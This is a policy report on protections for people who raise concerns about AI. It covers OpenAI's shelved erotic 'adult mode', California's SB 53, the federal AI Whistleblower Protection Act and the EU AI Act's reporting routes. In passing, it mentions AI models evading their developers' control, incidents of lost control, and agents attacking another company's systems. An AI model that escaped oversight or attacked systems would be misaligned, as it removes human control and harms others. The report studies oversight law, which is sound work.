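| October 2025 | Altman announces the feature for December | Everyone, including staff who learned of it from his post |
| December 2025 | OpenAI moves the target to early 2026 | Everyone |
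| By early January 2026 | The head of product policy objects | People in the internal discussions |
| Early January 2026 | OpenAI dismisses her | People inside the company |
| January 2026 | The outside advisers object | OpenAI and the advisers |
| February 2026 | The Journal reports the dismissal and mentions that the advisers had asked OpenAI to reconsider | Everyone |
| Early March 2026 | OpenAI postpones the feature with no new date | Everyone |
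| Later in March 2026 | The Journal reports the details of the advisers' warning | Everyone |
| 26 March 2026 | OpenAI confirms that the feature is on hold | Everyone |

The public therefore first heard about both objections in February, when the executive had already lost her job.

### The executive's objections and her dismissal

Ryan Beiermeister was OpenAI's vice president for product policy. Her team wrote the rules for using the company's products and designed ways to enforce them, so judging whether an erotic chatbot could be made safe was part of her job. According to sofokleous10.gr's *OpenAI* (2026), participants in the discussions told the Journal that she doubted that OpenAI's safeguards against child exploitation material were good enough and that the company could keep minors away from erotica. She also worried that users would become more emotionally attached to AI personalities.

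OpenAI fired Beiermeister in early January 2026, after a leave of absence. The Currency, which carries the opening of the Journal's article, reports that the company told her it was for sexual discrimination against a male colleague. She said, "The allegation that I discriminated against anyone is absolutely false." OpenAI said that she had made valuable contributions and that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

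The public evidence does not settle who is right. Beiermeister had opposed a product that the chief executive had announced personally, and she lost her job a few months after the announcement, so suspicion is understandable. But opposing a launch does not make someone innocent of unrelated misconduct, and OpenAI could not ignore a complaint just because it was about a critic. To judge the case, an outsider would want to know when the colleague complained, who investigated, and how OpenAI had handled similar complaints about people who supported the launch. The company's later retreat from adult mode doesn't show why she was dismissed, since she could have been right about the product whatever the reason.

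Employees who shared her doubts may have been unable to see that evidence either. Even if OpenAI's account is entirely true, some would have wondered what would happen to them if they spoke up. Beiermeister's published statement addressed the discrimination allegation, and her objections to the product became public because other people described them to a reporter.

### What the advisers were told

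OpenAI picked the council's eight members, who were researchers and other experts. According to *OpenAI unveils "wellness" council; suicide prevention expert not included*, they had met once before OpenAI announced the council, to meet the teams working on ChatGPT and the video generator Sora. They were to meet regularly after that to discuss sensitive topics. OpenAI says the council helps guide its work on mental health, but OpenAI gave the members no power over releases.

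In January 2026 OpenAI briefed its wellbeing advisors on adult mode, and they unanimously objected, according to the Journal's reporting as retold in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. They argued that erotica could make users emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find ways around the age restrictions. One advisor mentioned users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with the chatbot, and said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". The Decoder calls this a vote, while Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* describes a unanimous warning, but even a vote would not have bound the company.

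OpenAI had already told the members that it would go ahead despite their concerns. Advisers can still improve the details of a product at that point, and they can resign or speak publicly if they think the whole idea is a mistake. Either would embarrass OpenAI, which had just advertised their expertise. But the public learned of the council's opposition from the Journal. Its February report on Beiermeister's dismissal mentioned that members had asked OpenAI to reconsider, as sofokleous10.gr recounts, and the details of their warning followed in March.

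### Why OpenAI shelved the feature

OpenAI had begun postponing adult mode before the council's January meeting. In December 2025 Altman sent staff a "code red" memo telling them to focus on improving ChatGPT's core, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI Pushes Back 'Adult Mode' Rollout*. That month Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications, said she expected the feature in the first quarter of 2026, according to a news report on LexisNexis. The advisers' January warning cannot have caused this first delay, though earlier doubts among the staff may have contributed.

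OpenAI gave a similar reason when it postponed the launch again in March. A spokesperson quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI is reportedly pushing back the launch of its 'adult mode'* said the company wanted to focus on work that was "a higher priority for more users right now", such as making ChatGPT more intelligent and more personal. The Decoder reports that OpenAI also acknowledged internal concerns and technical problems.

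At one point OpenAI's age-detection system mistook about 12% of minors for adults. The Decoder puts ChatGPT's underage users at about 100 million a week, so if that error rate applied to all of them, the system would have misclassified about 12 million. Staff were also struggling to allow erotica while reliably blocking scenes of abuse. Retraining models that had previously avoided erotic content was difficult too, according to Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot*.

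These failures overlap with the objections, though they are often treated as an alternative explanation. Beiermeister and the advisers had said OpenAI could not keep children out, and the company's own error rate supported them. OpenAI's engineers might well have found the fault without any warning, but the objectors may have contributed by insisting that it was a reason to wait.

Commercial priorities probably mattered a good deal. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports that OpenAI closed Sora, its video generator, in the same week that it shelved adult mode, and that a planned $1 billion investment from Disney then collapsed. Objections to erotica do not easily explain the closure of Sora. *What OpenAI’s erotica retreat really means* (2026), from Georgetown University's CSET, summarises an Axios article that connects the decision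 on adult mode to a wider move towards business tools as competition increased. But Altman had suggested that erotica would raise growth and revenue, so the company needed some reason to think the feature was no longer worth the trouble.

Investors may have given the advisers' objections more force. Business Today (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that investors and employees were worried about emotional dependence and the exposure of minors, and that people inside OpenAI had debated scrapping adult mode entirely. The advisers had the same concerns, but investors also had financial leverage. Publicity may have added to the pressure, as *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026) describes growing concern about the company's reputation as well as about harm to society.

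OpenAI heard the objections from Beiermeister and its advisers and kept to its plan, so the objections alone did not stop adult mode. They were more likely one of several reasons OpenAI shelved it. They identified real faults, which made the product slower to finish and, once reporters had the story, more embarrassing to launch. By late March OpenAI was looking for projects to drop, and this one had few defenders. The public record does not show whether the company would have shelved the feature if nobody had talked to the press.

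Anthropic published a response to Apollo's objections and launched a repaired model without asking Apollo to re-evaluate it. OpenAI, by contrast, told its advisers that it would launch adult mode despite their objections, but then put it on hold. The advisers' success may not last, because OpenAI didn't promise to abandon adult mode and gave them no say over whether to revive it.

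## American whistleblower law for AI workers: California's SB 53 and the federal bill

An employee who opposes a launch and fears losing their job over it depends mostly on state law, because no general federal statute protects private-sector whistleblowers. Most frontier developers are headquartered in California, where the main protection is section 1102.5 of the Labor Code. It bars employers in every industry from punishing employees for disclosing what they have reasonable cause to believe is a breach of federal, state or local law. Employees can report to a government or law enforcement agency, someone with authority over them, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem, according to Justia's *CA Labor Code § 1102.5* (2024).

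Section 1102.5 does not protect employees who report dangerous but legal conduct, a gap that the "Right to Warn" signatories complained about. In *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, LawAI, a legal research organisation, gives the example of an employee who tells the government that a newly released model can help someone make a biological weapon. Unless the release violated some law, section 1102.5 would not stop the company from firing that employee.

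The employee might also face a lawsuit over trade secrets. Since 2016 federal law has given immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only if they do so to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

California closed part of this gap in September 2025 with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which State Senator Scott Wiener wrote. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill in Congress, would close more of it.

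### New duties that any employee can report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to frontier developers, meaning those that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. A "large" frontier developer is one that, with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the only publicly known frontier developers in January 2026 were OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI counted as large. The list has probably grown since, because companies keep training larger models.

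Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and none may make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A large developer that breaks these rules faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

Breaking these duties is now illegal, so section 1102.5 applies to employees who report violations. If a large developer ignores its published framework, any of its employees can report it, including those who don't work on safety.

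Two provisions weaken this. A developer can change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so an employee may find that the rule a launch would have broken no longer exists. A false statement also doesn't count as a violation if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances.

### Dangers that break no law

SB 53 also protects some reports of dangers that break no law, but only if they come from a "covered employee", defined as someone responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". LawAI considers this definition unclear. Critical safety incidents include unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) that leads to loss of property, so a broad reading could cover anyone who works on information security. A narrow reading would cover only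 safety team members who deal with catastrophic risks. A court may have to decide between them, perhaps in a case like that of the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed.

The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. The legislature defined that as a foreseeable and material risk that the development, storage, use or deployment of a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

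- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition covers internal deployment as well as public release, which is valuable because outsiders know least about internal use. It also covers a frontier developer's smaller models. But it leaves out a lot. LawAI points out that it excludes a risk of 49 deaths and any cyberattack directed by a human, however large. The definition would also exclude a model that gave terrorists excellent help with conventional explosives.

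Two cases show how narrow this protection is. Ryan Beiermeister's reported objections to OpenAI's adult mode had nothing to do with weapons, autonomous crime or loss of control, so SB 53 would have protected them only if she had reasonable cause to think the company was breaking the law. An employee who foresaw the break-in at Hugging Face would have come closer to qualifying, since it involved agents attacking another company's systems. But that employee would also have needed good reason to expect more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

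SB 53 can protect employees who report catastrophic risks before harm occurs, because the law defines those risks by what is foreseeable. The San Francisco Public Press, in its investigation of the bill, wrongly lists all reports made before harm occurs as "not protected". Tracy Rosenberg of the transparency group Oakland Privacy told the newspaper that a whistleblower would need a crystal ball to prove how much damage a risk would cause. The law doesn't require proof, only reasonable cause to believe the risk is catastrophic. Still, it is very hard to estimate whether an unfamiliar failure would injure 40 people or 60, and an employee who could lose a career over the answer may well stay quiet.

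### Where a report can go

A covered employee can report a danger that breaks no law to California's Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct it. LawAI notes that the law does not define "federal authority" and that the term may not include members of Congress. The employee can report a danger to the Office of Emergency Services only if it also involves a suspected breach of law, even though that office receives the companies' own incident reports.

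SB 53 lets covered employees use the Attorney General's existing whistleblower hotline. Officials must keep a caller's identity confidential during the initial review, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). LawAI's statement that the external channels don't require confidentiality therefore seems too strong. Confidentiality is less certain after the initial review, and the Attorney General may send reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies.

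Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. Each month, the company must update the person who made a report on its investigation and what it has done in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses of wrongdoing.

This is the closest SB 53 comes to giving employees standing. The company cannot ignore the concern, and its directors cannot later claim they were not told. But the company may answer every month that it has looked into the matter and plans to do nothing.

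The law also doesn't forbid a company from working out who sent an anonymous report, and LawAI warns that this will be easier if only a small group can use the channel. Employees need only good faith to use the channel, but SB 53 protects them from retaliation only if they have reasonable cause for their belief. Someone who properly reports an honest but poorly supported suspicion could therefore have no claim under SB 53 if the company identified and punished them.

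### Proving retaliation

Suppose a covered employee warns the Attorney General about a model in March and loses her job in May, and the company says it was cutting costs. She first has to show that her warning was more likely than not a contributing factor in her dismissal, though it need not have been the main one. The company then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence, a considerably higher standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons.

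This rule gives employees strong protection, because employers rarely admit to retaliation and often have other reasons to offer. An employee can also ask a court for an injunction, an order that could keep her in her job while the case continues. The judge must consider whether refusing the injunction would frighten her colleagues into silence, and an appeal does not suspend the order. If she wins, the court may make the company pay her lawyers.

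SB 53 also forbids developers to sign contracts that prevent covered employees from making protected reports, even if the company never tries to enforce them. Developers must tell covered employees about their rights, either by posting a notice at work or by sending one each year that the employee acknowledges. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) credits the law with recognising that employees need to learn about their rights.

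Section 1102.5 forbids an employer to punish an employee because a family member blew the whistle, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code*, but SB 53's own provisions do not mention families. A couple who work for the same developer would therefore have more protection if one of them reported a breach of law than if one reported a danger that broke no law.

### The September amendments

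SB 53 followed a more ambitious bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Newsom then commissioned the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which favoured extending whistleblower protection to contractors and other third parties. Early drafts of SB 53 covered contractors, board members and corporate officers as well as employees. Between 2 and 5 September 2025, a few weeks before Newsom signed the bill, amendments limited the special protection to employees in safety-related roles.

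The Assembly committee says legislators narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, and dropped a plan for independent audits starting in 2030.

Some changes from the early drafts strengthened the whistleblower provisions. In a draft described by LawAI, a danger had to threaten more than 100 people, and the final law lowered that number to 50. That draft also protected reports of false or misleading statements about critical risk, whereas the final law protects reports of any breach of its transparency rules. The narrowing of who can report is harder to defend. The Signals Network, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers, had backed an early draft but told San Francisco Public Press that this narrowing threatened transparency and accountability.

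Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, gave the newspaper two reasons for accepting a narrower law. Companies feared for their trade secrets, and he thought protecting too many people would increase the number who might use the law unfairly. Wiener said he could not recall the details of the late changes, and his office declined to say who was involved.

The argument about trade secrets is fairly weak. SB 53 protects only reports to officials and to people inside the company, so it wouldn't protect a contractor who sold secrets to a rival. Gandhi's concern about misuse is more serious, because an employee who expects to be fired could file a warning first and force the company to meet the higher standard of proof. But contractors could do this no more easily than employees, and AI companies use contractors for important safety work such as red-teaming, in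 which testers try to make a model misbehave.

Business groups wanted to leave whistleblower law unchanged. In a letter reproduced in the California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations argued that existing law already covered AI and set a clear standard because it protected reports of illegal acts. Researchers often disagree about what counts as a risk, they wrote, so people would interpret "specific and substantial danger" differently.

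The business groups have a point about uncertainty, but their evidence that existing law was adequate is weak. They cited the Sarbanes-Oxley Act as protecting reports of dangers to public health. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) describes the main whistleblower section of Sarbanes-Oxley as covering employees of publicly traded companies who report shareholder fraud. American law already protects workers in other industries who report dangers that break no law. San Francisco Public Press found that federal laws for aviation, cars and railways protect both employees and contractors who report safety hazards. These laws undercut both Wiener's claim to have broken new ground and the business groups' claim that the standard is unworkable.

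### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S.1792) in 2025 with co-sponsors from both parties. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the House companion (H.R.3460).

The federal bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their role. They could report a breach of federal law connected with AI, or a company's failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The bill does not require a minimum number of deaths or limit the ways in which the harm could happen. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) notes that workers could also report security weaknesses that would let a foreign country or criminals steal a model's weights or a company's technical secrets.

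An objection like Beiermeister's would have a better chance under this bill. Exposing minors to erotica or making users dependent on a chatbot might count as a danger to public health, and the bill protects reports to a supervisor. A court would still have to decide whether the danger was substantial and specific. Bullock and Arnold expect that the bill would not protect reports about highly speculative future harms.

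A worker who suffered retaliation could file a complaint with the Secretary of Labor, and the bill also provides for claims in court. As in California, the worker would have to show that the report was a contributing factor in the retaliation. The deadline would be six years after the retaliation, or three years after the worker learned the important facts if that is later, with an absolute limit of ten years. Workers could not sign away these rights, and an agreement to take disputes to private arbitration would not block a claim.

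| | SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Employees in safety-related roles; other employees can report breaches of law under section 1102.5 | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
| Subject | Catastrophic risks and breaches of SB 53 | Substantial and specific dangers that the company has not handled appropriately; security weaknesses; breaches of federal law connected with AI |
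| Recipient | California's Attorney General, federal authorities, superiors, and covered colleagues who can investigate | US Attorney General, regulators, law enforcement, Congress, supervisors, and colleagues who can investigate |
| Proof | Report contributed to the punishment; employer must rebut this with clear and convincing evidence | Report contributed to the punishment; burden then shifts to the employer |
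| Remedy | Injunctions, lawyers' fees and other remedies under state law | Reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and compensation, including the costs of the case |

Gitau and colleagues support the bill but want to delete the words about a company's failure to respond appropriately. They argue that whistleblowers would have to prove both the danger and the inadequate response, and that a company could defend itself by pointing to almost any response, even a cosmetic one. The reasonable-belief standard may reduce this problem, since a court might ask only whether the worker reasonably thought the response was inadequate. But the phrase about the company's response has no settled meaning in federal whistleblower law, and an employee deciding this year whether to speak can't wait for judges to define it. A company that is handling a danger well also has no good reason to punish the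 person who mentioned it.

The bill also omits breaches of state law. An employee who reports a violation of SB 53 can rely on section 1102.5, but a contractor generally cannot. The federal bill would protect the contractor only if the problem was also a danger or a breach of federal law. Gitau and colleagues propose adding state laws on AI to the bill. They would also protect people who refuse an order they reasonably believe is illegal, or who help a colleague make a report.

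In June 2025, Bullock and Arnold thought the bill was as likely to pass as any AI measure they had seen, because it had support from both parties and no substantial opposition from industry. It had still not become law in July 2026, when Gitau and colleagues were suggesting amendments. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

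### Evaluators

Neither measure clearly protects the staff of third-party evaluators. A researcher at Apollo works for Apollo, not for the developer whose model she tests. If she discovered and reported that the developer had published only the favourable results or misled a regulator, the developer could end her access or stop working with Apollo. Dana, the invented tester from the first section, would therefore gain very little from SB 53 or the federal bill.

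Gitau and colleagues would extend the federal bill to anyone who has access to a non-public AI system, or to related safety information, under a written agreement. They would also ban retaliation by any organisation that can use a contract to influence the person's work for the developer. They cite the experience of Sarbanes-Oxley. The Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under that law, many because the worker's employer was a private subsidiary of the public company. Congress later amended the law to cover subsidiaries.

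Protecting evaluators is difficult because developers also change them for ordinary reasons, such as price, expertise or a disagreement about methods. If every critical report gave an evaluator a legal claim when its contract ended, developers might hire fewer critical evaluators. A narrower rule could protect reports to the authorities but not ordinary test findings. That would leave most commercial decisions alone while still covering an evaluator who discovers that a company has lied.

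### Going public

Neither measure explicitly protects an employee who goes to the press. Gitau and colleagues would protect public disclosure in three situations: when official channels have not produced adequate action within a reasonable time, when the person reasonably believes the danger is imminent and serious, and when the person reasonably believes that using official channels would be futile or lead to retaliation or the hiding of evidence. Their proposal would not cover classified information.

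The employee would decide whether official channels had failed, and a court could later review whether that decision was reasonable. The "Right to Warn" letter left open who would make this decision.

Gitau and colleagues acknowledge that no American law directly protects employees who disclose information to the public in the way proposed. LawAI warns that publicising a dangerous capability could help criminals or foreign governments reproduce it. The case for protection is strongest when the danger is imminent, because there may be no time to wait for an official. It is weaker when an employee merely expects official channels to be useless, because many frustrated employees probably expect that.

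### Rewards, pay and penalties

SB 53 offers whistleblowers no reward, and the federal bill would pay them only to compensate for retaliation. The SEC, by contrast, has paid more than $2.2 billion to over 444 whistleblowers since 2012, according to Bullock and Arnold. That averages roughly $5 million each. The SEC funds these awards from penalties on companies that break the law. A similar scheme would be hard to apply to dangerous but legal conduct, because there would be no penalty to share.

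Back pay is harder to calculate at companies that pay heavily in shares. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures suggesting that the median engineer at Anthropic earns about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. If a court counted only cash, double back pay would come to between 86% and 112% of the engineer's normal total pay, so the doubling would roughly offset the missing equity. Courts might count equity under the bill as it stands, but the law is unsettled, so Gitau and colleagues want Congress to mention equity explicitly.

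They also want protection for foreign workers, who may have to leave the country if they lose their jobs. Their amendment would let these workers stay and work for up to two years at a time while a complaint is pending. For someone on an employer-sponsored visa, this seems at least as important as back pay, which could arrive years after they had to leave.

Fines are another weak point. California can fine a company up to $10,000 for violating its whistleblower protections. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in that much about every 11 minutes. The federal bill has no separate fine. Gitau and colleagues propose fines of up to 1% of worldwide revenue per violation, or up to $200 million for a company with $20 billion in revenue. They would add prison terms of up to a year for individuals who knowingly and wilfully retaliate, and up to five years if the whistleblower had disclosed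 a substantial and specific danger.

*AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) favours criminal penalties because a rich company can treat compensation as a business expense. A large fine seems reasonable, because the current one is too small to influence anyone. Prison is harder to justify while courts have not settled which dangers workers are protected for reporting, and it might make managers reluctant to dismiss a critic for genuine misconduct.

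### What officials can do with a report

A protected report may reach an official who cannot do much about it. If a large developer has violated its own framework, California's Attorney General can sue for a penalty of up to $1 million. But LawAI finds that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a danger involves no breach of the law. It also finds that the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks. SB 53's whistleblower provisions do not let anyone halt a training run or a release.

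Officials may also lack the expertise to judge a report. Ganz and Koch recommend that any agency receiving AI disclosures have technical specialists available. California's legislative analysts expected that if the state's Department of Justice hired staff to enforce SB 53, the cost might start in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. At the salaries Anthropic pays engineers, that amount would cover very few people who understand frontier models.

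From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must send the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised totals, the first official count of how employees use the law. The totals will cover only reports from covered employees that the Attorney General has reviewed, so they will exclude concerns that stayed inside a company. California exempts the individual reports from its public records law, which protects whistleblowers but also prevents outsiders from checking how the state handled each report.

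SB 53 also sets no deadline for the Attorney General to reply, so an employee who goes to the state may hear nothing. An employee who uses a large developer's internal channel is entitled to monthly updates.

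## Reporting and complaint rights under the European Union's AI Act

Unlike California's law, European law sets a deadline for officials to reply to a whistleblower. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, binds any company that places an AI system or general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based, as the law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office.

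The Act applies the European Union's Whistleblower Directive, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), instead of setting detailed whistleblower rules of its own. The relevant provision is Article 87, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*. The directive sets minimum standards that each member state writes into national law, so the details vary by country.

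The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The amendments did not change Articles 85 to 94, which contain the whistleblower clause, the rights to complain and the Commission's powers over general-purpose models. However, they rewrote Article 75, which now gives the AI Office much stronger powers over some finished products, such as chatbots.

### Who can report, and what counts as a breach

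The Directive protects current and former employees, job applicants, self-employed contractors, shareholders, board members and anyone who works for a contractor or supplier. It also protects relatives and colleagues who might face retaliation for someone else's report. The person reporting must have learned of the breach through work and had reasonable grounds to believe the information was true, so an honest mistake does not remove the protection.

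Dana, the invented tester, would be far better protected under these rules than under SB 53 or the federal bill, if her firm was in the EU. The Directive also protects her employer, and it forbids retaliation such as blacklisting and the early cancellation of a contract for services. But it would be harder to show that a developer had declined to renew the contract because of her report.

Location seriously limits who is protected. According to the website artificialintelligenceact.eu, protection depends on a working relationship governed by EU law. Most frontier developers employ most of their staff in the United States. An engineer in San Francisco could send a report to the AI Office but might have no protection under either European or Californian law.

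Reports must concern a breach of EU law, but a danger that the company is handling badly will often be one. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning serious effects across the EU on matters such as health, safety or security. The law presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The duty to assess and reduce these risks narrows the gap that the "Right to Warn" signatories complained about, and the employee doesn't have to estimate how many people a danger might kill. The Directive also covers breaches that are very likely to happen and conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without formally breaking it.

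The gap is wider before a model's release. The Act's 2024 text, in the ETO AGORA database of AI laws, excludes research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market. An employee who objects to a training run, or to internal use of an unreleased model, may therefore have no breach of the Act to report.

### Inside, outside and in public

The EU's Whistleblower Directive requires companies with at least 50 workers to have an internal reporting channel. They must acknowledge a report within seven days and, within three months, tell the person who made it what they have done or plan to do, and why. This is more than OpenAI promises people who raise safety concerns.

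Employees may also report to a public authority without first reporting to their company. Those who report to an EU body such as the AI Office get the same protection as those who report to a national authority.

The Directive protects people who go public in three situations:

- They have reported to an authority, and nobody took appropriate action within the deadline.
- They reasonably believe the breach may be an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, for example because the damage would be irreversible.
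- They reasonably believe that reporting to an authority would bring retaliation or has little chance of working, for instance because someone might destroy the evidence.

These situations are close to those in which Gitau and colleagues want Congress to protect public disclosure. They could be hard to identify in AI, since an employee may be sure that a model is dangerous without knowing whether the harm is one week or two years away. Member states have also written protection for public disclosure into national law differently, often with restrictions that make it a last resort, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

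The burden of proof is lighter for employees than in California. A dismissed employee needs to show only that she made a report and suffered harm, not that the report contributed to her dismissal. The court then presumes retaliation, and the company has to prove that it dismissed her on properly justified grounds. She cannot sign these rights away, and she is not liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement if she reasonably believed that she had to do so to reveal a breach of the law. An exit agreement like OpenAI's old one therefore could not lawfully stop a protected report.

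### A year of rules without full protection

The Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act itself only since 2 August 2026, the date given in the Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act*. The duties of model providers had applied for a year by then. During that year, the Directive already covered product safety, consumer protection, privacy and network security, so employees whose reports also revealed a breach in one of those fields could claim protection. Others had to rely mainly on confidentiality or broader national laws.

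The AI Office opened its online reporting tool in November 2025. In its description of the *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the European Commission invites reports from people with a professional connection to a model provider or to a company whose AI systems the Office supervises. They can write anonymously in any official EU language, attach documents, and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox.

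The AI Office confirms receipt of a report within seven working days and says within 14 whether the matter falls within its powers, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. Feedback follows within three months, or six in exceptional cases. This gives the whistleblower some standing with the regulator, although the regulator may decide to do nothing. The Commission's page for the tool gives no figures on how many people have used it or what happened to their reports.

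### Objectors with no job to lose

The AI Act also gives rights to people who have never worked for the developer. It distinguishes a model from an AI system, which is a product built on a model, such as a chatbot.

| Route | Who may use it | What the authority must do | What it could restrict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint under Article 85 | Any person or organisation | Take the complaint into account under its own procedures | A system |
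| Request under Article 75 | National market surveillance authorities, which check that products follow EU rules | Say within four months whether it will act, with reasons if it will not | A system |
| Complaint under Article 89(2) | Downstream providers, meaning businesses that build products on another company's model | Examine the complaint, with no stated deadline for a decision | A model |
| Qualified alert under Article 90 | The EU's scientific panel | Nothing specific; the Commission "may" use its powers | A model |

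Complaints under Article 85 normally go to a national authority (SpringLex, *Article 85 Right to lodge a complaint with a market surveillance authority*, 2024). Since the July amendments, the AI Office has had sole responsibility for most systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, which should include ChatGPT and Claude. It also has sole responsibility for systems built into very large online platforms.

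The European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool* limits the right to complain by excluding complaints about Articles 53 to 55, which set out the duties of model providers. A member of the public can use the form to complain that a chatbot does not disclose that it is an AI, but not that the developer skipped safety tests on the model.

Only a downstream provider has a formal right to complain to the AI Office that the developer of a general-purpose AI model has broken the rules. Under Article 89 (ai-act-law.eu), it must describe the facts, identify the rules it thinks the developer broke and explain why. It must also identify itself, according to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). The Commission promises to handle the complaint confidentially and to say if it falls outside the Office's remit. Downstream providers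 are a sensible choice because they see how a model behaves in ordinary use. But they depend on the developer for the model, and a small firm may hesitate to accuse a supplier it cannot easily replace.

National authorities have the strongest claim to an answer from the AI Office, which must take "utmost account" of their requests under the amended Article 75. A campaign group that wants reasons from the Office may do better to persuade a national authority to write on its behalf, though this works only for AI systems.

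Approved consumer organisations can also ask a national court for an injunction if a breach of the AI Act harms consumers' collective interests, because the Act now falls under the EU's rules on collective actions.

### The scientific panel

The Commission appointed the panel on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. Its 60 members include Yoshua Bengio, who endorsed the "Right to Warn" letter, and Jacob Hilton, who signed it.

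Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel can issue an alert when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level". It does not need to allege a breach of any rule, so this is the one formal route designed for dangers that may be legal. The panel can also alert the Office to a model that meets the conditions for systemic risk. A majority of the members must agree, according to SpringLex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), which means at least 31 of the 60. This stops one alarmed expert from issuing an alert alone, which protects developers, but it may be slow in an emergency. Outsiders can write to the panel's members but have no right to an alert or a reply.

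The Commission had expected to use the panel much earlier. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap*, reported that the Commission would rely on the panel's alerts from August 2025 until its own full investigative powers began a year later. The panel had no members for the first ten months of that period.

On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting about incidents in which developers lost control of models. The European Commission's description of the *AI Scientific Panel*, updated on 5 November, mentions the meeting but no qualified alert.

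### What the Commission can do to a model

A report, complaint or alert can prompt the AI Office to demand documents and then evaluate the model. Under Article 93, the Commission may ask the provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has confirmed, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Because of the fine, a request to restrict, withdraw or recall a model is close to an order to stop its release. But this power concerns models on the market, and it does not clearly cover training runs or a company's internal use of an unreleased model.

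For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can order a company to fix a breach and can restrict or recall the product. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until the company complies. People who can complain have no right to make the Office use these powers.

### The Code of Practice

The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, describes a voluntary way for developers to meet their duties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI signed its safety chapter, while Meta refused to sign the Code.

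Signatories agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate models with systemic risk, in addition to running their own tests. They may skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they searched early and could not find a suitable evaluator. After release, they should also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable versions of the model and to the versions with the fewest safeguards.

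Signatories promise not to sue these evaluators, or cut off their access, for testing the model or publishing findings. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger public safety or use their findings as a threat. A developer may delay publication by 30 business days, or longer in exceptional cases, such as when publishing the findings would increase the danger. These terms are much better for evaluators than OpenAI's published contract terms, though OpenAI's also cover testing before release.

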